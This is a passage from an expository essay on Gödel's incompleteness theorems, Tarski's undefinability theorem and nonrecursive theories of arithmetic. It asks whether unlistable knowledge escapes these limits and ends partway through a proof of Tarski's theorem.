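# Whether nonrecursive knowledge escapes the limits found by Tarski and Gödel, and how a claim of complete knowledge could be checked

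## What Gödel and Tarski proved, and what each theorem assumes

Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Tarski's undefinability theorem are results in mathematical logic from the 1930s that limit what a formal theory can prove and what a formal language can define. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent theory contains a little arithmetic and a machine could list its theorems, then it can neither prove nor disprove some statement of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of that language. Both results are about symbols and sets of symbols, but philosophers have also asked whether they limit knowers, including an omniscient god.

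Grim (1988), in *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth*, imagines an ideal knower who draws every logical consequence of what he knows. His basic knowledge can include infinitely many propositions of physics, as long as some algorithm could list all of it. Gödel's theorem then applies, and Grim concludes that such a knower "already knows too much to know everything". Someone who claims complete knowledge could reply that these limits hold for algorithms and languages, and that their knowledge is neither. Grim allows, at this stage of his argument, that an omniscient being might be a different kind of knower. How far the reply works depends on what each theorem assumes, and the assumptions differ considerably.

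### Arithmetic and its theories

The language of arithmetic has five symbols of its own: 0, S (for "plus one"), +, × and <. It also uses variables and the ordinary logical vocabulary of "not", "and", "or", "if", "for all", "there is" and the equals sign. On the standard interpretation, the variables range over the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which makes every sentence true or false. For instance, ∀x∃y(x = y + y) means that every number is even, which is false. Numerals are strings of S's in front of a 0, so SS0 names 2.

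A formula with a free variable *defines* the set of numbers of which it is true. Formulas can also define operations and properties that none of the five symbols stands for. For example, z is the remainder on dividing x by y if z < y and, for some w, x = (y × w) + z. Other formulas define exponentiation and primality.

A theory is a set of axioms in some language, and its theorems are the statements that follow logically from them. The weakest theory that matters here is Q, the logician Raphael Robinson's arithmetic. *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems* (Heck 2022) gives it eight axioms. Zero is not a successor, different numbers have different successors, and every number except zero is a successor. Two axioms fix addition (x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y), where S means "the successor of"), two fix multiplication in the same stepwise way, and the last defines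 "less than" through addition. Heck finds it hard to imagine anyone disputing Q without disputing the coherence of arithmetic altogether.

Q is a weak theory. It proves 0 ≠ 1, 1 ≠ 2 and so on for each number, but it does not prove the generalization that no number is its own successor. Heck shows this with an interpretation that adds one extra object to the natural numbers. The object is its own successor, every sum that involves it equals it, and products are defined so that all eight axioms of Q hold. The generalization is false in this interpretation, so Q cannot prove it. Peano arithmetic, or PA, removes this weakness by adding induction, which says for every formula A(x) that if 0 satisfies it, and n + 1 satisfies it whenever n does, then all numbers satisfy it. This gives PA infinitely many axioms, though a machine can recognise each of them. PA proves that no number is its own successor,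 that addition commutes, and much of ordinary number theory.

It is important to distinguish three properties of theories. A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction. It is *sound* if all its theorems are true of the ordinary natural numbers. It is *complete* if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory may prove falsehoods. For example, the interpretation with Caesar in it shows that Q remains consistent when we add the axiom that some number is its own successor, although that axiom is false.

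### Codes, algorithms and formulas

Gödel represented sentences by numbers. Any mechanical code works. Heck assigns each primitive symbol a hexadecimal digit (0 gets the digit b, the equals sign gets f) and reads a string as one long numeral, so the sentence 0 = 0 becomes bfb, or 3,067 in decimal. Proofs are finite sequences of formulas, and they are numbered in the same way. Questions about which sentences have proofs then become questions about numbers, and formulas of arithmetic can express those questions.

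Logicians call a set *recursive* if some algorithm can decide in finite time whether any given item is a member, and *recursively enumerable* (r.e.) if some algorithm can list its members, though it may never confirm that an item is absent. Nearly everyone in the field accepts the Church–Turing thesis, which says that these technical notions match the intuitive idea of an algorithm. The set of correct PA-proofs is recursive, because an algorithm can check a proof line by line. The set of theorems of PA is r.e., because an algorithm can run through all the proofs and list their last lines, but it is not recursive if PA is consistent. If a set and its complement are both r.e., the set is recursive, because an algorithm can run the two lists side by side until the item appears on one of them.

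Arithmetical formulas are graded by their quantifiers, and this grading connects algorithms with definitions. A quantifier is bounded if it ranges only over the numbers below some limit, and an algorithm can check a sentence with only bounded quantifiers by going through the cases. A Σ1 sentence puts "there are numbers such that" in front of a condition with only bounded quantifiers, and a Π1 sentence puts "for all numbers" there instead. For example, the claim that a certain polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers is Σ1, and the claim that it has none is Π1. Each further switch between "there is" and "for all" raises the grade by one, to Σ2, Π2 and so on. Every arithmetical sentence is equivalent to one with a grade on this scale.

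Q, though weak, proves every true Σ1 sentence, because some particular numbers make the sentence true and Q can verify that they do. The r.e. sets are exactly the sets that Σ1 formulas define, because a number belongs to an r.e. set exactly when there is a stage at which the algorithm lists it. Formulas in general define many more sets. For example, putting "not" in front of the formula for provability in PA gives a formula that defines the set of sentences PA does not prove, but no algorithm lists that set if PA is consistent. The set of polynomial equations without whole-number solutions is another example.

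### The diagonal lemma

All the limiting results rest on one construction. Let T be any theory that contains Q, and let A(x) be any formula with one free variable. The *diagonal lemma* states that there is then a sentence G for which T proves

G ↔ A(⌜G⌝),

where ⌜G⌝ is the numeral for the code of G. Whatever property A expresses, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that this very sentence has the property.

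Heck introduces the proof with an English example, in which the gap in a phrase is filled with the phrase's own quotation. "Frogs eat x" becomes the false sentence 'Frogs eat "frogs eat x"'. In arithmetic, numerals replace quotation marks. Given the code n of a formula with one gap, let d(n) be the code of the sentence that results from filling the gap with the numeral for n. A machine can compute d, so Q can prove the value of d(n) for each particular n. Now let B(x) be the formula "A holds of d(x)", let b be the code of B(x), and let G be B(b). Then G is the sentence "A holds of d(b)". But d(b) is the code of the sentence that results from filling the gap in B(x) with the numeral for b, and that sentence is G. So G is true just when A holds of G's own code, and Q can prove this equivalence.

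The full proof is clumsier because arithmetic has no function symbol for d, so the proof has to use a formula instead. The logician George Boolos told Heck that a graduate student of his once wrote out that formula in primitive notation, on about six pages.

*Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cautions against making too much of the common description of G as a sentence about itself, because the lemma gives G and A(⌜G⌝) the same truth value but not the same meaning. For the dispute about knowledge, it matters more that the lemma requires T to contain Q but does not require that an algorithm can list the rest of T's axioms.

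### Gödel's two theorems

In J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 version, the first incompleteness theorem is that every consistent r.e. extension of Q is incomplete. An r.e. extension of Q is a theory that includes Q and whose axioms some algorithm can list. The theorem covers PA, and also the standard axioms of set theory, because one can translate Q into them.

For sound theories the proof takes a few lines. Let T be a sound r.e. extension of Q. Its theorems form an r.e. set, so some formula Prov(x) of arithmetic defines them. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence G such that

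G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝)

is a theorem of Q, and therefore true. Suppose T proves G. Then Prov(⌜G⌝) is true, so G is false, and T has proved a falsehood, which contradicts its soundness. Hence T does not prove G. But then ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) is true, so G is true and ¬G is false, and T, being sound, does not prove ¬G either. T is incomplete, and G is a Π1 truth that it misses. These lines never use the listing algorithm directly. They use the formula Prov(x), which the algorithm supplied.

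Gödel did not want to rely on the notion of truth, which many in his philosophical circle distrusted, so he replaced soundness with a condition on proofs called ω-consistency. It excludes theories that prove of each number separately that it lacks some property and also prove that some number has it. Q with the false axiom about successors is such a theory. Rosser then showed that consistency alone is enough if a different sentence is used. His sentence R is equivalent to the claim that for every proof of R there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code. Suppose T is consistent and proves R. Then T also proves, for each of the finitely many smaller codes, that it does not belong to a proof of ¬R. So T proves that R has a proof and that no proof of ¬R has a smaller code. This amounts to ¬R, so T is inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption. Suppose instead that T is consistent and proves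 ¬R, by a proof with code p. Then T proves that no code up to p belongs to a proof of R, and that any proof of R must therefore have a code larger than p. So T proves R, and is again inconsistent.

The theorem fails if any of its conditions is dropped. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so it is trivially complete. A theory with too little arithmetic can also be complete. Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that the arithmetic of addition without multiplication is complete and decidable. The theory must also be recursively enumerable (r.e.). In *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories*, Salehi and Seraji (2016) single out as especially misleading the popular version that omits this condition and says any sound theory containing PA is incomplete. True arithmetic, the set of all true arithmetical sentences, is sound, contains PA and is complete, but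 it is not r.e. Careful texts sometimes omit the condition too. Heck remarks in passing that no consistent theory proves all true Π1 sentences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says in effect that complete theories are decidable. Both statements are true of r.e. theories, as intended, but without that restriction true arithmetic is a counterexample to both.

Gödel's theorem shows only that G cannot be proved in T. A theory that adds G to T as an axiom proves it immediately, but there is then another truth that the new theory cannot prove. Grim considers adding an infinite series of these unprovable truths, or an infinite series of such series, and finds that the knower still falls short of omniscience as long as an algorithm can list what was added.

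The second incompleteness theorem concerns Con(T), the arithmetical sentence that no number codes a T-proof of 0 = 1. If T is a consistent r.e. extension of PA, then T does not prove Con(T). (A theory somewhat weaker than PA would do, but Q is too weak for the standard proof.) The proof carries out the reasoning of the first theorem inside T. That reasoning shows that if T is consistent, then T does not prove G. Formalized, it becomes a T-proof of Con(T) → G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which the first theorem rules out.

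The second theorem, unlike the first, depends on how the consistency statement is worded. If one defines "proof" in Rosser's manner, as a proof with no earlier refutation, even Q can prove that a consistent theory containing Q has no "proof" of 0 = 1. The second theorem therefore needs a provability formula that meets certain conditions. For instance, T must prove that whatever follows from provable sentences by a single inference is itself provable. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that, for such a formula, T proves "if A is provable, then A", which states T's soundness for A, only when T also proves A itself.

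Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA in 1936 with a form of induction that goes beyond PA, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not make consistency unknowable. The theorem does imply that if PA is consistent, so is PA together with the axiom ¬Con(PA). That theory proves the false sentence that PA is inconsistent, yet it never yields a contradiction. Consistency is therefore poor evidence that a body of answers is true.

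### Tarski's theorem and the hierarchy of languages

For arithmetic, Tarski's theorem is that truth is not arithmetically definable, meaning that no formula of the language of arithmetic is true of exactly the codes of that language's true sentences. The proof applies the diagonal lemma to the negation of the supposed truth formula. The statement of the theorem involves no axioms or algorithms, and Heck points out that the argument does not assume a formal theory, meaning one with a recursive set of axioms. The argument does assume that the language contains negation, that it can express substitution on codes, and that its sentences obey classical logic.

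In 1930, before his incompleteness theorem was in its final form, Gödel was trying to prove the consistency of a stronger theory by arithmetical means. He needed a notion of truth for this, ran into paradoxes of the liar type ("this sentence is false"), and concluded that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. Incompleteness follows almost at once. An arithmetical formula can define the set of provable sentences of an r.e. theory but not the set of true sentences, so the two sets differ. If every provable sentence is true, some true sentence must lack a proof. Unlike the proof through G, this argument does not identify such a sentence.

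Tarski held that truth can be defined for a language if the definition is given in another language. *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (Tarski, 1944) separates the object language, whose sentences are being assessed, from the metalanguage, in which one discusses them. The predicate "true" for sentences of the object language belongs to the metalanguage. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth*, German is the object language and English is the metalanguage. Tarski counted a definition of truth as correct only if it implies, for each sentence of the object language, an equivalence of the form "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains that the defining condition must also not contain the word "true", or the definition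 must at least be provably equivalent to one that meets this requirement.

For arithmetic, the remedy produces a hierarchy of languages. The first, L0, is the language of arithmetic. The second, L1, adds a predicate True0 that holds of exactly the true sentences of L0, so truth for L0 is definable in L1. But the diagonal lemma applies to L1 as it did to L0, so no formula of L1 defines truth for all of L1, including its new sentences containing True0. Adding a predicate True1 for the true sentences of L1 gives L2, and so on, with truth for each language definable only in languages later in the hierarchy.

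### What "nonrecursive knowledge" could mean

The table sets out what the results need.

| Result | Axioms | Language | Consistency or soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal lemma | Include Q; the rest need not be r.e. | Can express substitution on codes | Neither |
| First theorem, simple proof | r.e., include Q | Arithmetic | Soundness |
| First theorem, Rosser's form | r.e., include Q | Arithmetic, or one into which Q translates | Consistency |
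| Second theorem | r.e., include PA or a little less | As above, with a well-behaved provability formula | Consistency |
| Tarski's theorem | No assumption | Arithmetic, with negation and classical logic | Neither: it concerns truth directly |

The claim "my knowledge is neither an algorithm nor a language" is ambiguous, and so is the phrase "nonrecursive knowledge" that often goes with it.

The speaker may mean that no algorithm can list what he knows, that is, that his knowledge is not recursively enumerable (r.e.). Such knowledge falls outside both of Gödel's theorems. Being nonrecursive is not enough, because the theorems of PA form a nonrecursive set and Gödel's theorems still apply to PA. Suppose his answers to all arithmetical questions are consistent, complete and in agreement with Q. If an algorithm could list them, they would form a complete, consistent r.e. extension of Q, which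 Rosser's form of Gödel's first theorem rules out. No algorithm can therefore list complete arithmetical knowledge, but being unlistable is not evidence that knowledge is complete.

He may mean, more strongly, that no formula defines the set of things he knows. Such a set cannot be r.e., because every r.e. set has a defining formula. But some sets that are not r.e. also have one, such as the set of sentences that PA does not prove. By Tarski's theorem, no formula in the language of arithmetic defines true arithmetic, so a person who knew all of true arithmetic would be an instance of the theorem, not an exception to it. The claim must also specify a language, since a formula of L1 does define true arithmetic.

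Or he may mean that no sentence expresses what he knows. This claim is about the individual items of his knowledge, while the other two are about the whole set, and it is independent of both. Each member of true arithmetic is a finite sentence that anyone could write down, although no arithmetical formula defines the set. Conversely, a shopkeeper may add up any bill correctly without being able to state a rule for addition. Her skill may not consist in accepting sentences, yet the sums she would give form a recursive set. Gödel's and Tarski's theorems are about sentences, so they do not apply directly to a skill or an act of awareness. To apply them, we need a set of sentences, and the natural choice is the set that the knower would affirm if asked about each one.

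## Which nonrecursive theories are complete

The set of PA's theorems is nonrecursive, yet PA is incomplete, so being nonrecursive is not enough to make a theory complete. If an algorithm could decide which sentences PA proves, we could go through all arithmetical sentences in a fixed order, accepting each one that PA and the sentences already accepted do not refute, and otherwise accepting its negation. Each step only requires deciding whether PA proves a certain conditional, which the algorithm could do. The accepted sentences would then form a complete, consistent extension of PA that a machine could list. Rosser's form of the first incompleteness theorem rules out such an extension, so no such algorithm exists.

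A theory of arithmetic that need not be recursively enumerable can be both sound and complete. True arithmetic is such a theory, although no algorithm lists it and no arithmetical formula defines it. Other nonrecursive theories may still be incomplete, depending on whether they are sound and whether a formula defines them.

### Sound theories with a definition

A theory is Σn-definable if some Σn formula defines its set of axioms, and Πn-definable if some Πn formula does. The r.e. theories are the Σ1-definable ones. Adding every true Π1 sentence to PA as an axiom gives a theory just outside this class. For every program that never halts, the new theory proves that it never halts. By Gödel's theorem, any sound r.e. extension of Q fails to prove some true Π1 sentence. The new theory is sound and proves all of them, so it is not r.e. It is still Π1-definable, because some Π1 formula holds of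 exactly the true Π1 sentences. Similarly, for each higher n, some Σn formula defines truth for Σn sentences and some Πn formula defines truth for Πn sentences. Tarski's theorem rules out only a single arithmetical formula that defines truth for all arithmetical sentences.

PA with the true Π1 sentences is nevertheless incomplete. Salehi and Seraji prove that, for every n above 0, no sound Σn-definable extension of Q proves all true Πn sentences. The proof follows the short proof of Gödel's first theorem, with a different provability formula. Let T be such a theory. T proves a sentence exactly when the sentence follows by pure logic from a conjunction of finitely many of T's axioms. Written out in arithmetic, this condition is a formula Prov_T(x), and it is Σn because the formula for the axioms is. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence G such that Q proves

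G ↔ ¬Prov_T(⌜G⌝).

The right-hand side is the negation of a Σn sentence, so it is Πn, and we can take G to be Πn as well. Since T is sound, G is true and T does not prove it, as in Gödel's case.

PA with the true Π1 sentences has a Π1 definition, which is also a Σ2 definition, so it doesn't prove every true Π2 sentence. If we add all the true Π2 sentences, the resulting theory doesn't prove every true Π3 sentence, and so on. Since every arithmetical formula is Σn for some n, every sound extension of Q that an arithmetical formula defines is incomplete. The proof is constructive, so a machine given the formula that defines a sound theory's axioms can write down a true sentence that the theory doesn't prove.

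This kind of result does not require full soundness. A theory is Σn-sound if it proves no false Σn sentence. As *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) records, Kikuchi and Kurahashi as well as Salehi and Seraji showed that any Σn+1-definable, Σn-sound extension of Q leaves some Πn+1 sentence undecided. For n = 0 this is Rosser's theorem, because Σ0-soundness is equivalent to consistency for extensions of Q.

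### Complete theories that are false

If we ask only for consistency, definable complete theories do exist. The method for building them comes from the logician Adolf Lindenbaum, and it is the procedure from the start of this section without the demand that an algorithm carry it out. Start with a consistent r.e. theory T0 that contains Q, and list all the sentences as φ0, φ1, φ2 and so on. At each step, let

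- Tk+1 = Tk + φk, if φk is consistent with Tk;
- Tk+1 = Tk + ¬φk, otherwise.

The completion is the union of all the Tk. It is complete because each sentence or its negation is added at some step. It is also consistent. If φk contradicts Tk, then Tk already proves ¬φk, so adding ¬φk introduces no contradiction. A contradiction in the union would need only finitely many axioms, so it would already have appeared at some finite step.

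Each step depends on whether a finite set of sentences is consistent with T0. This condition is Π1, because it holds exactly when no number codes a proof of a contradiction. A sentence belongs to the completion if some finite record of correct decisions ends with it, which is a Σ2 condition. This is equivalent to a Π2 condition, because a sentence is absent exactly when its negation is present. The completion is therefore Δ2, meaning that it has both a Σ2 and a Π2 definition.

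A Δ2 set is close to computable. By a lemma of Joseph Shoenfield, a set is Δ2 exactly when a machine can give provisional answers about membership and revise each one only finitely often. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) proves a formal version of this lemma. For this completion, the machine accepts φ0 until it finds a contradiction, if it ever does, and then switches to ¬φ0 and reconsiders the later sentences. Every answer eventually settles, but no algorithm can tell in general when one has, because otherwise the completion would be recursive.

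Salehi and Seraji conclude that Rosser's theorem does not extend to definable theories, even Π1-definable ones. They also find that two published proofs of such an extension are wrong. One would imply that Q plus all true Π1 sentences leaves some Σ1 sentence undecided, but that theory decides every Σ1 sentence.

These completions must contain errors, and we know in which class of sentences. Robert Jeroslow proved in 1975 that if the theorems of a consistent extension of PA form a Δ2 set, the theory omits some true Π1 sentence. Petr Hájek generalized this in 1977: if the theorems of such an extension form a Δn set, it omits some true Πn−1 sentence. Jeroslow's result holds because Rosser's argument also works one level up. A theory that proves all true Π1 sentences also proves every true Σ2 sentence, because substituting suitable numbers for the existentially quantified variables leaves a true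 Π1 sentence. Such a theory therefore proves all true Σ2 sentences, as Q proves all true Σ1 sentences, and Rosser's construction applies to it if it has a Σ2 definition.

A complete theory that omits a true sentence contains its negation. So whenever we complete PA by Lindenbaum's method, taking the sentences in any order a machine can generate, the result includes a false statement that some program halts. We can restrict the errors to higher grades by starting from Q together with all true Πn sentences. The completion is then right about every sentence up to grade n and still has an arithmetical definition, but it must be wrong about some sentence of grade n + 1.

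A set of axioms may have a simple definition even when the axioms themselves are complicated, and complete theories usually need complicated axioms. Enayat, Łełyk and Visser (2025), in *Completions of Restricted Complexity I, Weak Arithmetical Theories*, start from a fact about the fragment of PA that has induction only for bounded conditions, plus an axiom that exponentiation is always defined. No consistent theory extending this fragment has a consistent completion whose axioms all stay below some fixed level of complexity, even if false sentences are allowed. The paper constructs exceptions for weaker systems, including one with induction only for conditions without quantifiers.

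A complete theory can lack an arithmetical definition and still be false. Every consistent extension of PA by finitely many axioms is r.e. and therefore incomplete, so at each stage of building a completion there is another sentence for which we can add either it or its negation. These choices produce as many completions of PA as there are infinite sequences of zeros and ones. Since there are only countably many formulas, almost all of these completions lack an arithmetical definition, and exactly one of those is true arithmetic.

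### An example: PA plus "PA is inconsistent"

Let P be PA plus the axiom ¬Con(PA). Gödel's second theorem implies that P is consistent if PA is. Walsh (2021) points out in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* that Rosser's theorem then gives a sentence that P leaves undecided, so P is incomplete.

We now go through the sentences in order. The commutativity of addition is a theorem of PA, so we add it. Con(PA) contradicts an axiom of P, so we add its negation. We add Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, unless the sentences accepted so far refute it. Either they refute it or they don't, so the completion is well defined even if we don't know which. We call the completion C.

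C contains the sentence that some number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1. This sentence is false, assuming PA is consistent. For each ordinary number, C also contains the true sentence that this number does not code such a proof, because PA can check each case. C also contains the sentence that there is a least number coding such a proof, and it settles every other arithmetical question about that number, such as whether it is even or odd. According to C, the number is larger than any number we can write down. These answers are consistent with each other. They correctly describe a different structure, in which the ordinary numbers are followed by further elements larger than all of them.

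C can be wrong about whether a program halts only by proving that it halts when it doesn't. If a program does halt, Q proves this, and so does C. So if C proves that a program never halts, the program never halts.

A theory can be consistent and complete, prove its own consistency, and still contain falsehoods. *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σn-definable theories* (Chao and Seraji, 2016) gives an example, which completes PA by Lindenbaum's procedure with Con(PA) at the head of the list. Con(PA) is true, so it is consistent with PA and the procedure adds it at the first step. From Con(PA), PA can prove that the procedure never runs into a contradiction, so the completion, when defined by that procedure, proves its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem does not forbid this, because its usual proof requires that whenever the theory proves A, it also proves that A is provable. Provability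 in the completion is Σ2, and the completion need not prove every true Σ2 sentence. By Jeroslow's result, this theory, too, proves that some program halts when in fact it never does.

A stronger form of Gödel's second theorem holds for some nonrecursive theories. Chao and Seraji prove that a Σn+1-definable, Σn-sound extension of PA cannot prove its own Σn-soundness. The case n = 0 is Gödel's theorem. *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (2026) credits Kikuchi and Kurahashi with an independent version, and extends a related theorem about models to some theories whose definitions quantify over sets of numbers as well as numbers.

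### When completeness does guarantee truth

C is consistent but not ω-consistent, because for each number n it proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but it also proves that some number does. A complete, ω-consistent extension of Q proves no false sentences, so true arithmetic is the only such extension.

The proof is by induction on the grade of a sentence. Let T be a complete, ω-consistent theory that contains Q. Q correctly decides every sentence with only bounded quantifiers, so T does too. Suppose that T proves every true sentence up to some grade, and let ∀z A(z) be a true sentence of the next grade, where the instances A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are of grades already covered. Then T proves every instance. If T did not prove ∀z A(z), it would prove the negation, since it is complete. T would then prove that some number fails A while also proving each instance of A, which contradicts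 ω-consistency. So T proves ∀z A(z). A true "there is" sentence of the next grade has a true instance of a lower grade, and T proves the sentence from that instance.

An ω-consistent theory that is incomplete can prove a false Σ3 sentence, according to a 1955 result of Georg Kreisel that Salehi and Seraji cite. They also find that restricted forms of ω-consistency give a less useful incompleteness theorem than soundness does. If a theory has a Σn+1 definition and is ω-consistent for Σn sentences, where n is at least 3, then it leaves some Πn+1 sentence undecided. But no single algorithm can find such a sentence from the definition of every theory of this kind, even with certain powerful oracles.

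### The ω-rule

ω-consistency forbids a theory to deny a generalization when it proves all its instances. The ω-rule goes further and lets us infer the generalization from them:

from A(0), A(1), A(2), … infer ∀x A(x).

*A note on restriction rules* (2023) traces the rule to David Hilbert. Ordinary arithmetic with this rule proves every true sentence, which Frittaion (2021), in *Completeness of the primitive recursive ω-rule*, calls almost trivial. We can prove a true sentence without quantifiers by calculation, and a true "there is" sentence from one of its true instances. If a "for all" sentence is true, all its instances are true. These are simpler and already have proofs, so the rule proves the original sentence. But to apply the rule, a reasoner would need infinitely many proofs at once, possibly with no method for producing them.

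Shoenfield showed in 1959 that a much more restricted rule suffices. We may apply it only when an algorithm produces a proof of A(n) for each n. A program can then serve as a finite code for an infinite proof. Frittaion shows that primitive recursive programs are enough. In these programs, the number of times each loop runs is fixed before the loop begins. Pakhomov and colleagues credit Kurt Schütte with priority for a completeness theorem of this kind that he published in 1956 and that is still little known.

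Schütte's method builds a search tree for each sentence. For the twin prime conjecture, stated as "for every x there is a pair of primes above x that differ by 2", the tree has one branch for each x, on which a program looks for a suitable pair above x. When it finds one, the branch ends in a fact that anyone can check. If the conjecture is true, every branch ends and the tree is a proof of it by the ω-rule. If it is false, some branch goes on forever and the tree is not a proof. The same program produces the tree in either case, and every inference in the tree is locally correct, so the only open question is whether all the branches end.

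The noncomputable step in the ω-rule is therefore recognising proofs. An algorithm can build the tree for any sentence, but to know that the tree is a proof we must know that it has no infinite branch, which for Schütte's trees is equivalent to knowing that the sentence is true. Frittaion shows that the set of codes of ω-proofs in general is as complicated as any set whose definition starts with "for every function from numbers to numbers" and continues with an arithmetical condition. This set is more complicated than true arithmetic, so a being who could recognise every ω-proof could also recognise every arithmetical truth.

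### Turing's and Feferman's progressions

Alan Turing proposed a different route in 1939. If we accept PA, we should also accept Con(PA), although PA does not prove it. Then we should accept that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, and so on. Turing continued the process through the ordinal numbers, which extend counting beyond the finite. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and, much later, ω² and ω^ω. Each ordinal gives the length of a *well-order*, an ordering in which no sequence of elements descends forever. The theories are

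- T0 = PA;
- Tα+1 = Tα + Con(Tα);
- Tλ = the union of all earlier theories, when λ has no immediate predecessor.

Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence, some theory of this kind at stage ω + 1 proves it. This might suggest that we could learn any such truth by repeatedly affirming the consistency of what we already accept.

The proof relies on the fact that many different programs can list the same axioms. An arithmetical sentence stating that a theory is consistent must refer to a program that lists its axioms. For example, a program could list the axioms of PA while checking even numbers for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and add 0 = 1 to its list if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the program lists exactly the axioms of PA. PA proves that if the theory this program lists is consistent, then Goldbach's conjecture is true, because a counterexample would put 0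 = 1 on the list. So Goldbach's conjecture, if true, follows from a consistency statement for PA. But to recognise that the statement is about PA, we must already know that the program never adds 0 = 1, which means knowing that the conjecture is true.

Turing's own construction hides the truth in a similar way. His systems of ordinal names leave no choice at the finite stages, so an odd description can first be chosen at ω, and the construction uses it one step later. Walsh quotes Turing's remark that his theorem "as usual is of no value", because the proof of Fermat's last theorem, for example, would in effect assume that Fermat's last theorem is true.

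Turing also considered local reflection, a stronger step than adding consistency. It adds, for every sentence A, the axiom "if A is provable, then A". He conjectured that iterating this step reaches every arithmetical truth. In 1962, Solomon Feferman refuted the conjecture but proved that every true sentence of arithmetic follows from PA when we iterate a stronger step, uniform reflection, along some well-order that an algorithm can compute. Uniform reflection adds, for every formula A(x), the axiom "for every number n, if A(n) is provable, then A(n)".

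Feferman's proof was so technical that few people know it. Pakhomov and colleagues replace it with three fairly simple steps:

1. For every arithmetical sentence φ there is a computable ordering L of numbers such that φ is true if and only if L is a well-order. A theory with the same arithmetical theorems as PA, but which can also speak of sets of numbers, proves this equivalence.
2. PA together with the principle of induction along L proves φ.
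3. If we iterate uniform reflection along L with one more element added at the top, the resulting theory proves induction along L, and hence φ.

We can compute L from φ without knowing whether φ is true. If φ is false, L has an infinite descending sequence, and we have no guarantee that the iterated theory is sound. The noncomputable step is therefore recognising that L is a well-order. In a second proof, Pakhomov and colleagues obtain L from Schütte's search tree for φ, so knowing that L is a well-order amounts to knowing that the tree has no infinite branch.

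The orderings need not be long. For every true Π3 sentence a well-order of length ω + 1 is enough, for every true Π5 sentence one of length ω² + 1, and lengths below ω^ω cover all arithmetical truths. The method's power comes from choosing an ordering whose well-foundedness encodes the sentence we want to prove, and it is hard to attribute that power to long iteration when the orderings are this short.

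No single computable well-order can yield all arithmetical truths, because the theory it produces is r.e., and Gödel's theorem applies. Feferman found infinite paths through a standard system of names for computable ordinals along which the theories together prove every arithmetical truth. However, Walsh notes that no such path can be defined even by a formula saying that there is a set of numbers that meets an arithmetical condition. True arithmetic can be defined by a formula of that form, so finding a path is harder than identifying the truths it would yield.

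A defender of progressions might reply that a reasoner should use only natural descriptions of ordinals, and that these might also be enough to prove every true Π1 sentence. Walsh takes this hope seriously, but nobody has precisely defined "natural" here, so there is no definite conjecture yet to prove or refute.

### Subjects that an algorithm can settle completely

Some subjects can be known completely by recursive methods. Presburger, for example, proved that the arithmetic of addition is complete and decidable. His method removes quantifiers one at a time. For instance, "there is a y such that x = y + y" becomes "x is divisible by 2". Once no quantifiers remain, a machine can calculate whether the sentence is true.

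Gödel's argument fails here because addition alone cannot express the coding of proofs. Every set of numbers that a formula with addition defines is periodic from some point on. The set of square numbers is never periodic, because the gaps between squares keep growing, so no such formula defines it, and therefore none defines multiplication. Tarski proved that the theory of the real numbers with both addition and multiplication is also complete and decidable. No formula of that theory defines the set of whole numbers, so Q's theorems about whole numbers have no counterpart in it.

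A decidable theory can still be hard to decide. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that, for any algorithm that decides the arithmetic of addition, the worst-case number of steps grows at least doubly exponentially with the length of the sentence.

The table compares the main kinds of theory, assuming PA is sound. "Definable" means definable by a formula in the full language of arithmetic.

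| Theory | r.e. | Definable | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic of addition only | Yes, and recursive | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its own language |
| PA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| PA with uniform reflection iterated along one computable well-order | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| PA with all true Πn sentences, for a fixed n above 0 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lindenbaum completion of PA + ¬Con(PA) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
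| Chao and Seraji's completion, which proves its own consistency | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Almost all other completions of PA | No | No | No | Yes |
| True arithmetic, which is also what PA proves with the ω-rule | No | No | Yes | Yes |

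## Whether nonrecursive knowledge escapes Tarski's theorem

Gödel's incompleteness theorem does not apply to someone who knows all of true arithmetic, because no algorithm can list what he knows. That does not exempt him from Tarski's theorem, since its proof does not require that an algorithm can list anything.

### The proof, line by line

Suppose that some formula True(x) in the language of arithmetic holds of the codes of true arithmetical sentences and of no other numbers.

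1. For every sentence A, the equivalence True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A is true. This restates the supposition.
2. Since the language contains "not", ¬True(x) is also a formula of arithmetic.
3. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence λ for which λ ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝) is true.
4. By line 1, with λ in place of A, True(⌜λ⌝) ↔ λ is true.
5. Lines 3 and 4 make λ ↔ ¬λ true. But λ is either true or false, and the equivalence fails in both cases.

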